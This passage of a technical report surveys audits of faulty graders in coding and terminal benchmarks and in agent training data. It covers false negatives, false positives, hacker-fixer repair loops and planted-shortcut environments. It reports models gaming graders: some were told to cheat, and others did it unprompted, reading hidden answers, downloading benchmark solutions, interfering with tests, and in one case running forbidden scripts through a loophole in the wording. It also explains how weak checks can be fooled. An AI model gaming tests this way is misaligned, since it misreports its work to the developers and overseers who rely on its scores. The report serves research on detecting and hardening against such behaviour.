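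An Echoverse experiment of similar length produced a much larger gain. Pandya and colleagues trained their fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning for 50 steps, or 6,400 attempts, in five applications. Its average score on 125 new tasks in those applications rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, equivalent to 11 or 12 tasks. Before training, they had kept only tasks that the model solved one, two or three times in four attempts. This favours tasks with varied outcomes, which should help if Sagtani and Garg's explanation is right. The model also had more left to learn because its demonstrations came from GPT-5.4, which itself often fails in these applications. The two experiments also differed in model, subject and reward, so the contrast supports the explanation but does not prove it.

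### Stronger models

The developer of a frontier model is in a different situation from these teams, which trained models of at most 35 billion parameters. Echoverse's gains from imitation depend on a stronger model that can demonstrate the work. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to imitate, so it must pay people for demonstrations or rely on the model's own attempts.

Reinforcement learning without a teacher is closer to that situation, but the evidence from the two Maco-RL models is mixed. The average gain was 16.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 5.7 for the stronger Qwen3.8. On bug fixing, however, the stronger model gained more, with 8.8 points compared with 1.2. The two models also followed different training schedules and trained on different numbers of tasks, so the figures do not show how gains change with ability.

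A frontier model has probably already been trained on many kinds of task, so one more ordinary environment might add almost nothing. An environment that targets a remaining weakness, as the code-hosting application did for GitHub tasks, might still help. A developer could test this by leaving one kind of work out of a large training run and then evaluating the model on it. The closest result so far comes from FeatureBench, where a 27-billion-parameter model completed more features in full but passed fewer of the tests after Maco-RL's first stage.

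## Audits of how often written specifications are wrong

Nearly all the public evidence on how often graders are faulty comes from coding and command-line tasks, where an auditor can rerun a disputed attempt. Most of it concerns benchmarks, because outsiders can inspect them. Some audits look for correct work that a grader rejects, and others for wrong work that it accepts.

### Correct fixes that fail

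SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI assembled in 2024, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, in the same format as SWE-Gym. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of problems that had passed this screening. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. In 59.4% of the 138 problems, the tests or the description had a fault that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

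This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that a strong model often fails, and faulty problems are bound to be common among those. If the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and any faults among the 362 would raise that figure. The audit also shows that three reviewers per problem had missed many faults. This is probably because a reviewer who reads a test can't foresee every correct fix it would reject, whereas 64 attempts produce some of those fixes.

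A model can still pass a faulty task if it has memorized the original fix, so its success doesn't prove that the task is fair. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

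### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and past attempts for every task in the benchmark and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, coding agents investigated each task several times by running the tests and searching the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken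 tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both rates could be too low.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. The table's examples of strict tests and an underspecified prompt come from the SWE-bench Verified audit. The misleading prompt comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the low-coverage example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The versions in Ana's task are invented.

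| Fault | Example | In Ana's task | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions | The title must contain "budget" | False negative |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests cover three reported problems, and the description covers one | The event must include a video link, which Ana never asked for | False negative |
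| Low-coverage tests | The tests check the core function but not several details that the instructions require | No check covers existing appointments | False positive |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt asks for one space, and the hidden test requires two | Ana asks for half an hour, and the grader requires an hour | False negative |

If a task's tests check requirements that its prompt doesn't state, the task can be classified as having either strict tests or an underspecified prompt. OpenAI attributed the fault to the tests in February and to the prompt by July. A developer could fix such a task by changing either.

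In both audits, most of the faults cause tests to reject correct work. In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited problems had overly strict tests and 18.8% had tests for unstated requirements. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agents and the engineers differed most on low coverage, which can let incorrect work pass. The agents judged it the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

Adding requirements to a task so that agents don't fail overly strict tests can leave some of those requirements untested. SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a list of requirements that includes details of the original fix, so that the agent can match what the tests look for. Based partly on Claude's analysis of individual tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argues that these lists often go far beyond what the tests check. When they do, an agent can ignore part of its instructions and still pass.

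Low coverage is also harder to notice, because faulty attempts look like successes. To find it, an auditor needs a wrong solution that passes.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests that the fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches, and the benchmark's own software ran them.

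A patch that passes may still be correct, because the attacker can solve the problem despite its instructions. Rajan therefore checks each passing patch against the reference fix:

1. A program compares the two texts, ignoring spaces, comments and one trivial difference in wording. It discards patches that match.
2. A second model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks which of them the bug report describes.
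3. The script runs twice with the reference fix, to eliminate inputs with unstable results, and once with each patch.

A task counts as hackable if a patch passes its tests but gives a different result from the reference fix on at least one input. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed the tests, on 14 tasks. Five of the 25 were copies of the reference fix, including every passing patch on three of the tasks. Of the other 20, 18 behaved differently from the reference. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of the total. Counting every task with a passing patch would have given 28.6%.

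A stronger attacker raised the rate on the same tasks. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are from three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Different result on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8% on average) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

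Writing a wrong patch that passes takes skill, because the patch must satisfy the tests for the bug without breaking anything else the tests cover. Sonnet 5.5 had at least one patch pass on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4, and on nearly all of those tasks a wrong patch also passed. Both models faced the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Of the 49 tasks, 35 were hackable in at least one of the three runs.

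An agent in training doesn't see the reference fix, so the last row better reflects its situation. Even without the reference, nearly a third of the attacker's passing patches matched the real fix. Rajan suggests that the model may have memorized these fixes, or that the shortest passing patch is often the correct one.

The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on inputs outside the bug report may be a valid alternative. No person read the Sonnet 5.5 patches. The 49 tasks come from only two projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

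Models might also benefit from weak tests without being told to cheat. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap exists because hackable tasks are also easier to pass honestly. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with tasks that the attacker had passed in some way, an effect was statistically detectable only after pooling the three attack runs.

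Repaired benchmarks can also accept wrong solutions. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 tasks from the new version, once without seeing the tests and once after reading them, and succeeded on 23 of them.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Attacks can show what a task permits, but they don't measure how often an agent that is trying to solve the task gets credit for a wrong fix. To study this, Rajan examined 5,016 recorded runs used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. SWE-smith creates the tasks by inserting a bug into working code, so the reference fix removes that bug.

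The sample contained one run per task from 12 code repositories, restricted to patches whose text differed from the reference fix. The check by execution gave a clear result for 873 patches:

- 530 (60.7%) gave a different result from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the bug report describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the 169. It called 91 of the others harmless, for example because only the formatting differed, and was unsure about 18.

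One of the wrong fixes removed a login service's checks for an encrypted connection. Another loaded only 400 of a library's 589 language definitions. The harmless group also contained faulty tasks. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did, so the task's description and its reference solution did not match.

A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% counting only those both models identified, and 10.5% counting those either model identified. A third review, of 40 cases, largely agreed with both. All the reviewers were Claude models, as was the model that wrote the test inputs, and no person labelled any of the cases. If these models misread a bug report in the same way, their agreement won't reveal the error.

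Rajan found lower rates in two other public sets of training runs. In R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a described input, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of 384 patches were confirmed as wrong fixes (95% interval 1.2% to 4.4%). That sample covers 229 repositories in proportion to their share of the data, so it represents its collection better than the SWE-smith sample does. Rajan also used a stricter rule for confirming wrong fixes in that sample, so the lower rate may not mean that the tasks are better.

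The confirmation rule can matter far more than that. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan tested 1,344 passing patches by leading models. Of these, 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement that the instructions state. Two models agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a final, stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the patches tested. A separate project, TestJack, writes extra tests that the reference fix passes, and rejects any attempt that fails them. It rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. That is close to Rajan's 40% before the reviews, although the models and attempts were different. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when a departure from the reference is serious enough to count as wrong.

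### Shortcuts in terminal tasks

Terminal tasks ask an agent to set up or repair a computer system through typed commands. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 of these tasks from five collections in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the grader without doing the task, but didn't show the models the grader's code.

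The models passed 4,848 times, and an LLM judge classed 75% of those passes as reward hacking. They were spread over 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. People checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no honest solution among them. This check does not show whether the judge missed any hacks.

In many of these tasks, the grader checked for a sign that the work had been done instead of checking its effect. One task was to write a script that copies a disk image, but the grader checked only that a file with the right contents existed, not whether there was a second, independent copy. Some tasks had several such gaps, so fixing one would leave others.

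As with the coding tasks, the rate depends on what the attacker knows. In a separate test on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% without access to the grader's code and 95% with it.

The rate is much lower among models that nobody has told to cheat. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reviewed its largest model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model attempted each of 89 tasks eight times, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each pass along with the task and its reference solution, and flagged 24 passes (4.8%) as reward hacking. Counting those as failures lowers the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

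| How the agent got its result | Flagged passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup files | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original project's public code | 5 |
| Used correct results that the task's files revealed | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Interfered with the tests | 2 |

Only two of the 24 attempts interfered with the tests. In the other 22, the agent got information from the environment or the internet that the task's author had not meant it to have. Better tests would not prevent this, since the final result can be correct. In one case, the agent accidentally lost the data it had to recover, found the benchmark's solution online, and then carried out a real recovery with the data it had downloaded. Whether that counts as solving the task depends on what the author wanted to measure.

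The 24 passes came from 10 of the 89 tasks, whereas Zeng and colleagues found in their audit that 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hackable. The studies used different models, and some tasks were repaired in the later version of the benchmark, but the contrast suggests that a model not told to cheat uses only some of the available shortcuts.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

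The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code, and they care about more than whether it passes the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the results for 265 patches that had passed the tests.

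Maintainers can disagree with one another, so they also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they were false positives in the usual sense. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to check code quality or conventions, but for a developer who wants code that a project would accept, leaving them out is still a gap between the intention and the written specification.

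The test conditions probably affected the results. Human contributors usually revise a patch after criticism, but the agents couldn't. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked new tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the problems.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They would have merged such a patch on only one task. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed and asked whether the task was fair, while METR asked whether particular failing patches were good enough to merge. A patch can be bad even if the tests are too strict. With only 27 tasks, the true rate for METR's question could also be as high as about 19%.

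### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Audit | Sample | Error sought | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Unfair or impossible task | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of tasks |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, with a close review of 286 | Any of the four faults | Agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4% and 34.1% of tasks |
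| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | 49 tasks from two projects | An attacker can pass with a patch that behaves differently | Execution against the reference fix | 22.4% to 57.8% of tasks |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | 873 accepted patches | Wrong fix | Execution, then models | 6.9% of patches |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | 384 accepted patches | Wrong fix | Execution, then models | 2.3% of patches |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 terminal tasks | An attacker can pass without doing the task | A model, with a human check of 49 tasks | 22% of tasks |
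| *K2-Horizon* | 500 accepted attempts | Reward hacking | A model | 4.8% of attempts |
| METR | 265 accepted patches | Not good enough to merge | Four maintainers | About half of patches, adjusted |

Some of these rates are shares of tasks and others are shares of accepted attempts. The two can differ widely, since a hackable task may accept a thousand honest solutions for every wrong one. OpenAI's rates mostly count tasks that reject correct work, while the other audits look for bad work that passes. A task can have both faults, so adding the rates would count some tasks twice.

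Even rates of the same kind don't carry over from one model to another. With $p$ again as the model's success rate, $a$ as the false-positive rate and $b$ as the false-negative rate, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{(1-b)\,p + a(1-p)}$$

With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0$, the share is 0.5% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 15% for one that is right 10% of the time, although the grader is the same. A low share of wrong passes can therefore reflect a capable model instead of a good grader. The share is largest on hard tasks, which developers prefer for training.

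### From benchmarks to private training tasks

Private tasks that developers make from repository histories probably have the same kinds of fault, since the public training set SWE-Gym also has many tests that reject correct fixes.

The error rates are harder to apply to private tasks, which could be worse because few training sets can be checked as carefully as benchmarks are. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task for 138 tasks, while a training set may contain tens of thousands. Automatically generated tasks are a particular concern. Of the 409 hackable tasks that Zeng and colleagues found, 238 came from SETA, a generated collection for training terminal agents.

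Tasks that experts write specifically for a benchmark could be better than tasks taken from repositories, and OpenAI recommends them for future benchmarks. Newer terminal tasks also seem harder to hack. When Rajan attacked 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 with Sonnet 5.5, only two accepted a wrong result. However, attacks can miss faults. Rajan also corrupted the reference answers on 40 tasks with scientific results and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong values. The attacks had not exposed any of these five graders.

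Selecting tasks by difficulty also changes the mix of faults. Developers usually remove tasks whose graders reject every attempt, but they may keep tasks whose graders accept wrong fixes, because those fixes give the model occasional successes. The remaining tasks may therefore have fewer false negatives than OpenAI's sample of hard problems, but not necessarily fewer false positives.

The attackers in these audits were told to cheat, which a model in training normally isn't. But a model in training can practise against the same graders for thousands of steps. The K2 Team's reinforcement learning included no tasks related to Terminal-Bench, so its 4.8% figure is for a model that had not practised on such tasks.

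None of these audits covers office work such as Ana's request, which often has no reference program to check the agent's result against. The closest evidence is Scale's test of its own graders on damaged office documents. For private coding tasks, Anthropic's study of reward hacking shows that vulnerable environments reach production training, but it doesn't show how common they are.

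## How specifications are checked and repaired

The audits covered tasks already in use for testing or training models, but a developer can look for the same faults before training starts. The order of the checks depends mostly on how much work each one takes. A program can run the first check on thousands of tasks overnight, while a person has to do the last one by reading.

### Six checks on one small task

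Suppose Ana gives her agent a list of five customer entries and the instruction "Remove the duplicate customers." Two are identical entries for Maria Lopez, two are for people called John Smith with different email addresses, and one is for Wei Chen. The reference solution deletes one of the Maria Lopez entries. The grader checks that no email address occurs twice and that the remaining entries are in their original order.

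| Final list | Right? | Original grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, five entries | No | 0 | 0 |
| Reference, four entries | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reference without the second John Smith | The instruction leaves this open | 1 | 0 |
| Reference, sorted by name | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Reference without Wei Chen | No | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | No | 1 | 0 |

To begin with, the untouched starting state must fail and the reference solution must pass. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on agents that operate desktop software, writes this condition as

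$$R(E_0) = 0, \qquad R(E^*) = 1$$

where $R$ is the grader's score, $E_0$ the starting state and $E^*$ the reference end state. The original grader meets the condition, yet it gives full marks to an agent that deletes every customer. The condition tests only two of the many possible final lists. *UI-Mate* also warns that the reference and the grader can share a blind spot, in which case they agree with each other and are both wrong. To reduce this risk, the Tencent team has a separate agent write the grader from the task's description, without seeing how the reference came about. Two agents built on the same model may still misread the description in the same way.

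Next, somebody who has not seen the reference does the task from the instruction alone. Ana's colleague assumes that the two John Smiths are one person with two addresses and deletes one of them. The grader gives her full marks, so the developer can't detect the ambiguity from the score. The developer discovers it only by comparing her list with the reference, and can then add to the instruction that customers are duplicates if they share an email address. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, required such a blind solve for every instruction they rewrote when repairing that benchmark. A second engineer, who knew neither the original task nor the reference, had to use the new text to write code that passed the hidden tests. A successful blind solve shows that the instruction is sufficient for one competent person. It takes as much work as doing the task, and it covers only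 the approach that this person takes.

The grader should also accept correct solutions that look different from the reference. Ana did not ask for any particular order, so a list sorted by name is fine, but the original grader rejects it. *UI-Mate* describes an automatic version of this check, in which a model constructs another legitimate end state and the grader has to accept it. A rejection means the grader is too strict, provided the alternative really is legitimate, which somebody has to judge. The check also covers only the alternatives that the model constructs.

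The opposite check is to damage a good result and see whether the grader rejects it. Removing Wei Chen from the reference exposes the worst fault in Ana's grader. The repaired grader requires every distinct entry from the starting list to appear exactly once, in any order. Rajan tested the graders for 40 scientific tasks the same way. A program made 780 wrong versions of the reference outputs, for example by scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran each through the task's real grader. One of the five faulty graders checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables that were missing the locations of the best results. Another accepted a map with every value 34% too high. Rajan did not repair that one, because a specialist has to decide how much error the method may have. Damage tests need no language model and are easy to repeat, but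 they find only the faults exposed by the kinds of damage somebody thought to generate.

If a language model does part of the grading, its verdicts need comparing with those of experts. Suppose the agent must also tell Ana what it removed, and a judge decides whether the message is accurate. Experts approve 90 of 100 messages. A judge that approves all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

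$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves. Both are 0.9 for this judge, so $\kappa$ is 0. Perfect agreement would give 1. Even a high value describes only the sampled messages, because a model can learn to write messages that fool a previously accurate judge, as the training experiments showed.

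Finally, somebody reads the agents' attempts. In Ana's task, a reader might find that the agent copied a cleaned list which the task's author had left in the folder. No check of the final state could reveal this, because the final list is correct. Reading failed attempts can also reveal faults in the task. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had a language model decide whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the team had missed when it compared the instructions with the tests. In one of them, the agent had to list the applications on a computer and use the folder name where an application had no readable name. Two of the agents reported "Sample.app", which seemed to follow the instruction, but the hidden test required "Sample".

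An agent's failure on a task does not by itself show that the task is faulty. Noronha and colleagues do not change a generated task that passes validation, even when agents fail it. If developers repaired tasks until agents passed, they would remove the difficulty along with the faults.

A repair can create a new fault, so *UI-Mate* repeats the start-and-reference check and the tests on both kinds of constructed end state after every change. It also splits the score into one result per requirement. With Ana's original grader, these separate results would show that the sorted list failed only on the order of the entries.

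### Attack, repair and confirm

Damaging a reference solution requires a developer to guess what an agent might get wrong, while adversarial repair uses agents to search for weaknesses in the grader. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026) describes a loop with three language-model agents. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer reads the record of the attack and edits the grader to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes. Otherwise, the loop restores the old grader and shows the fixer what went wrong. The loop stops when the hacker no longer succeeds.

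Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by writing a grader that rejects nearly everything. Checking that the grader accepts the reference solution would take less compute, but the reference solves the task in only one way. In one experiment that relied on this check, the fixer blocked a legitimate programming feature along with the real exploits. The check missed this because the reference solution did not use that feature.

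In October, Zeng and colleagues extended the loop and tested whether a weaker model could protect graders against stronger ones. They first moved each grader into a separate container that receives only the agent's finished files, so the agent could no longer tamper with the grading program. GPT-5.6-Luna then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The hacker could read the grader's code, which partly made up for its being weaker than the models the grader had to withstand.

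A repair had to pass three tests. A reviewer checked that it did not remove a real requirement or change the task. The repaired grader had to accept all the known honest solutions. A solver with no access to the reference or the grader's code then had to complete the task from scratch. On a task to build an image classifier, the repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected the new solver's program, which used a file that the grader no longer received. The fixer added the file to the list of files the grader receives and kept the new checks.

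The team then had stronger models attack the repaired graders. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Opus 5's instructions | Original graders | Separate container | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat, without seeing the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat, with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Do the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

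The separate container accounted for more than half of the drop in the rate from 69.9% to 12.1%, before any grader had new checks. Most of the remaining drop came in the first two rounds of repair, which brought the rate to 18.3%. The language-model calls the team could count cost $152.59 for 105 tasks, or about $1.45 per task, but this total excludes some of the judging and reviewing.

Honest success fell by about two percentage points. Some of that loss may be correct, because the team counted any pass by an agent with honest instructions as an honest solution, and a few of those passes may have been wrong. Honest success fell much further, to 71.2%, when the team left out the three tests on repairs. Attacks with the grader's code also succeeded less often, at 57.5%, so a developer who measured only attacks would have preferred these graders even though they rejected more honest solutions.

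When Opus 5 could see the grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts after the loop, and at least once in three tries on 71.6% of the tasks. A model in training does not normally see this code but can learn from its scores what the grader accepts, so it falls somewhere between the two kinds of attacker. Zeng and colleagues leave training a model on the repaired tasks to future work.

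The results were weaker on the generated SETA tasks. The success rate of attacks by Opus 5 without access to the grader's code fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and honest success fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. The method also needs a solver that can do the task. Only 155 of the 241 SETA tasks passed the preliminary checks, which included whether Luna could solve them. Tasks too hard for the current solver stay unrepaired, so the method may miss those most useful for training a stronger model.

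### Repairs that do not repair

Rajan measured how often repairs by language models are themselves wrong. He started with coding tasks where patches known to be wrong had passed the tests, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write additional tests to block those patches. A useful test has to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch, and a program can check both by running the test.

Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Graders that included these 65 tests would have rejected correct work. Rajan examined six of them and found an ordinary programming mistake in each. One checked that a function did the reverse of what its documentation describes.

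Many repair procedures ask a language model to judge whether a new test blocks the wrong patch. Across four versions of Rajan's procedure, the judge approved tests 92 times, and 61 of those verdicts could be checked by running the tests. Thirty of the 61 were wrong. Fourteen tests failed on the reference fix, and 16 passed on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, so they blocked nothing. When a program first discarded the tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts. In the version without that filter, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

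Execution also exposed two mistakes in Rajan's own software that had produced no error message. One had replaced the file of wrong patches, so the later versions wrote tests against 20 patches, 19 of which were not the confirmed ones. The other applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A developer who reads only the judge's verdicts would not notice either mistake.

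Eight tasks and one fairly old model are a small basis for a general error rate. Later results suggest that models can write good repair tests when a program checks every one. Rajan obtained tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data. In each case, the reference passes the test and the wrong fix fails it. But each test was checked against only those two programs, so it may miss a slightly different wrong fix, or reject a correct one that works differently from the reference, as the repair that blocked a legitimate feature did.

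### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro after an automated audit flagged 387 of its 731 tasks. Engineers revised the flagged tasks until about 700 tasks in the collection passed the audit. Two new audits then flagged 200 tasks, so passing an automated audit was poor evidence that a task was sound.

The 23 engineers who reviewed those flags spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often where the auditing model had flagged the instruction as giving the solution away. Their rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix implements it. They did not loosen tests to fit instructions, because that would have changed what the benchmark measures.

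The table sorts the 480 tasks that the team repaired or retired by their main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or container affects the score whatever the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
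| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

On 223 tasks, the team changed only files used in grading, for instance by narrowing a test run from a whole project to the part that mattered. The total, 66% of the benchmark, is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks asked for the wrong thing. These grading changes explain much of the gap between that total and OpenAI's lower figures for the same benchmark. Faults in the grading software can still determine whether a run passes. In the old version, 44 runs by two models failed because the agent had edited a file that the grader also needed to change. After the repair, no runs failed for this reason.

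Clearer instructions also helped systems solve more tasks. All five systems in a comparison failed the application-listing task until its instructions said to remove the ending ".app", after which all five solved it. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions, of which 18 were for tasks that every system had failed with the old text. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

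The team also blocked internet access during attempts, except for the connection to the model. With open access, a leading model had copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those when the team blocked the source. The team now grades each patch in a fresh container, so changes an agent made elsewhere in its own container no longer affect the grade.

On the repaired benchmark, the best system passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and every task is passed by at least one system. Dan and colleagues take this to confirm that every task is solvable. But a patch can pass without being right. In a test of 100 tasks, Rajan hacked 23 repaired tasks, and on another 35 a patch passed that his checks could not classify as right or wrong. One accepted patch was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments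 used in the tests.

The checks used in the repair explain this result. The reference had to pass, an empty patch had to fail, and a second engineer's honest solution had to pass wherever the instruction had changed. None of these checks was designed to find wrong patches that pass. The engineers also wrote no new tests, so they retired nearly all the tasks whose tests they noticed were weak, while tasks with weak tests they had missed stayed in the set. Adversarial repair instead begins with wrong attempts that pass and uses honest solutions only as a safeguard. A developer needs both procedures to reduce both kinds of error.

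### Planted shortcuts

Counting how often a model takes shortcuts in ordinary attempts requires judges to recognise them, and judges miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts that software can detect. For each one, a function $h(\text{observation}, \text{action})$ equals 1 if the action uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to interpret the attempt.

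One study built text games with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file that contains the answer. Across 12 models, 17.2% of runs used at least one shortcut. In most games and for most models, the rate rose as the game became harder. Forbidding such behaviour in the prompt lowered the rate but did not eliminate it. Results for one kind of shortcut also poorly predicted results for another, so a model that ignores a hidden answer may still exploit a bug in a game's rules.

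*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 terminal tasks. Each task's reference solution and tests are in a folder inside the agent's workspace, with a note describing its contents. A program records every time the agent opens one of those files.

| Warning in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| The environment may contain a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% | 59.8% |
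| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the realistic case, because a developer who knew about a particular leak would remove it. This warning roughly halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not help with Gemini.

These rates are lower limits on reward hacking, since the software detects only the planted shortcuts. But opening a file is not always cheating, especially without a warning. In one attempt with no warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had found and read the folder, and offered to redo the work without it. A prohibition is also a written specification and can have the same gaps as a task. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts there and reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction mentioned only reading.

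Planted shortcuts measure the model's behaviour but not the quality of the real grader. A developer can also use them to test the people or models that read attempts. The software records which attempts opened the planted files, so the developer can easily count how many of those attempts a reader misses.

### What a proof can establish

Tests check a program on only some inputs, while a formal proof, verified by a system such as Lean, can cover every possible input. But someone still has to judge whether the formal requirement is the right one, as Gupta and Joshi pointed out.

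A sorting function makes a simple example. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on software specifications, recommends property-based tests, which check a general rule on thousands of random inputs instead of comparing a few outputs with known answers. Its sample test for sorting checks that no item in the result is larger than the next. Written as a requirement for a function $f$ and every list $L$, this is

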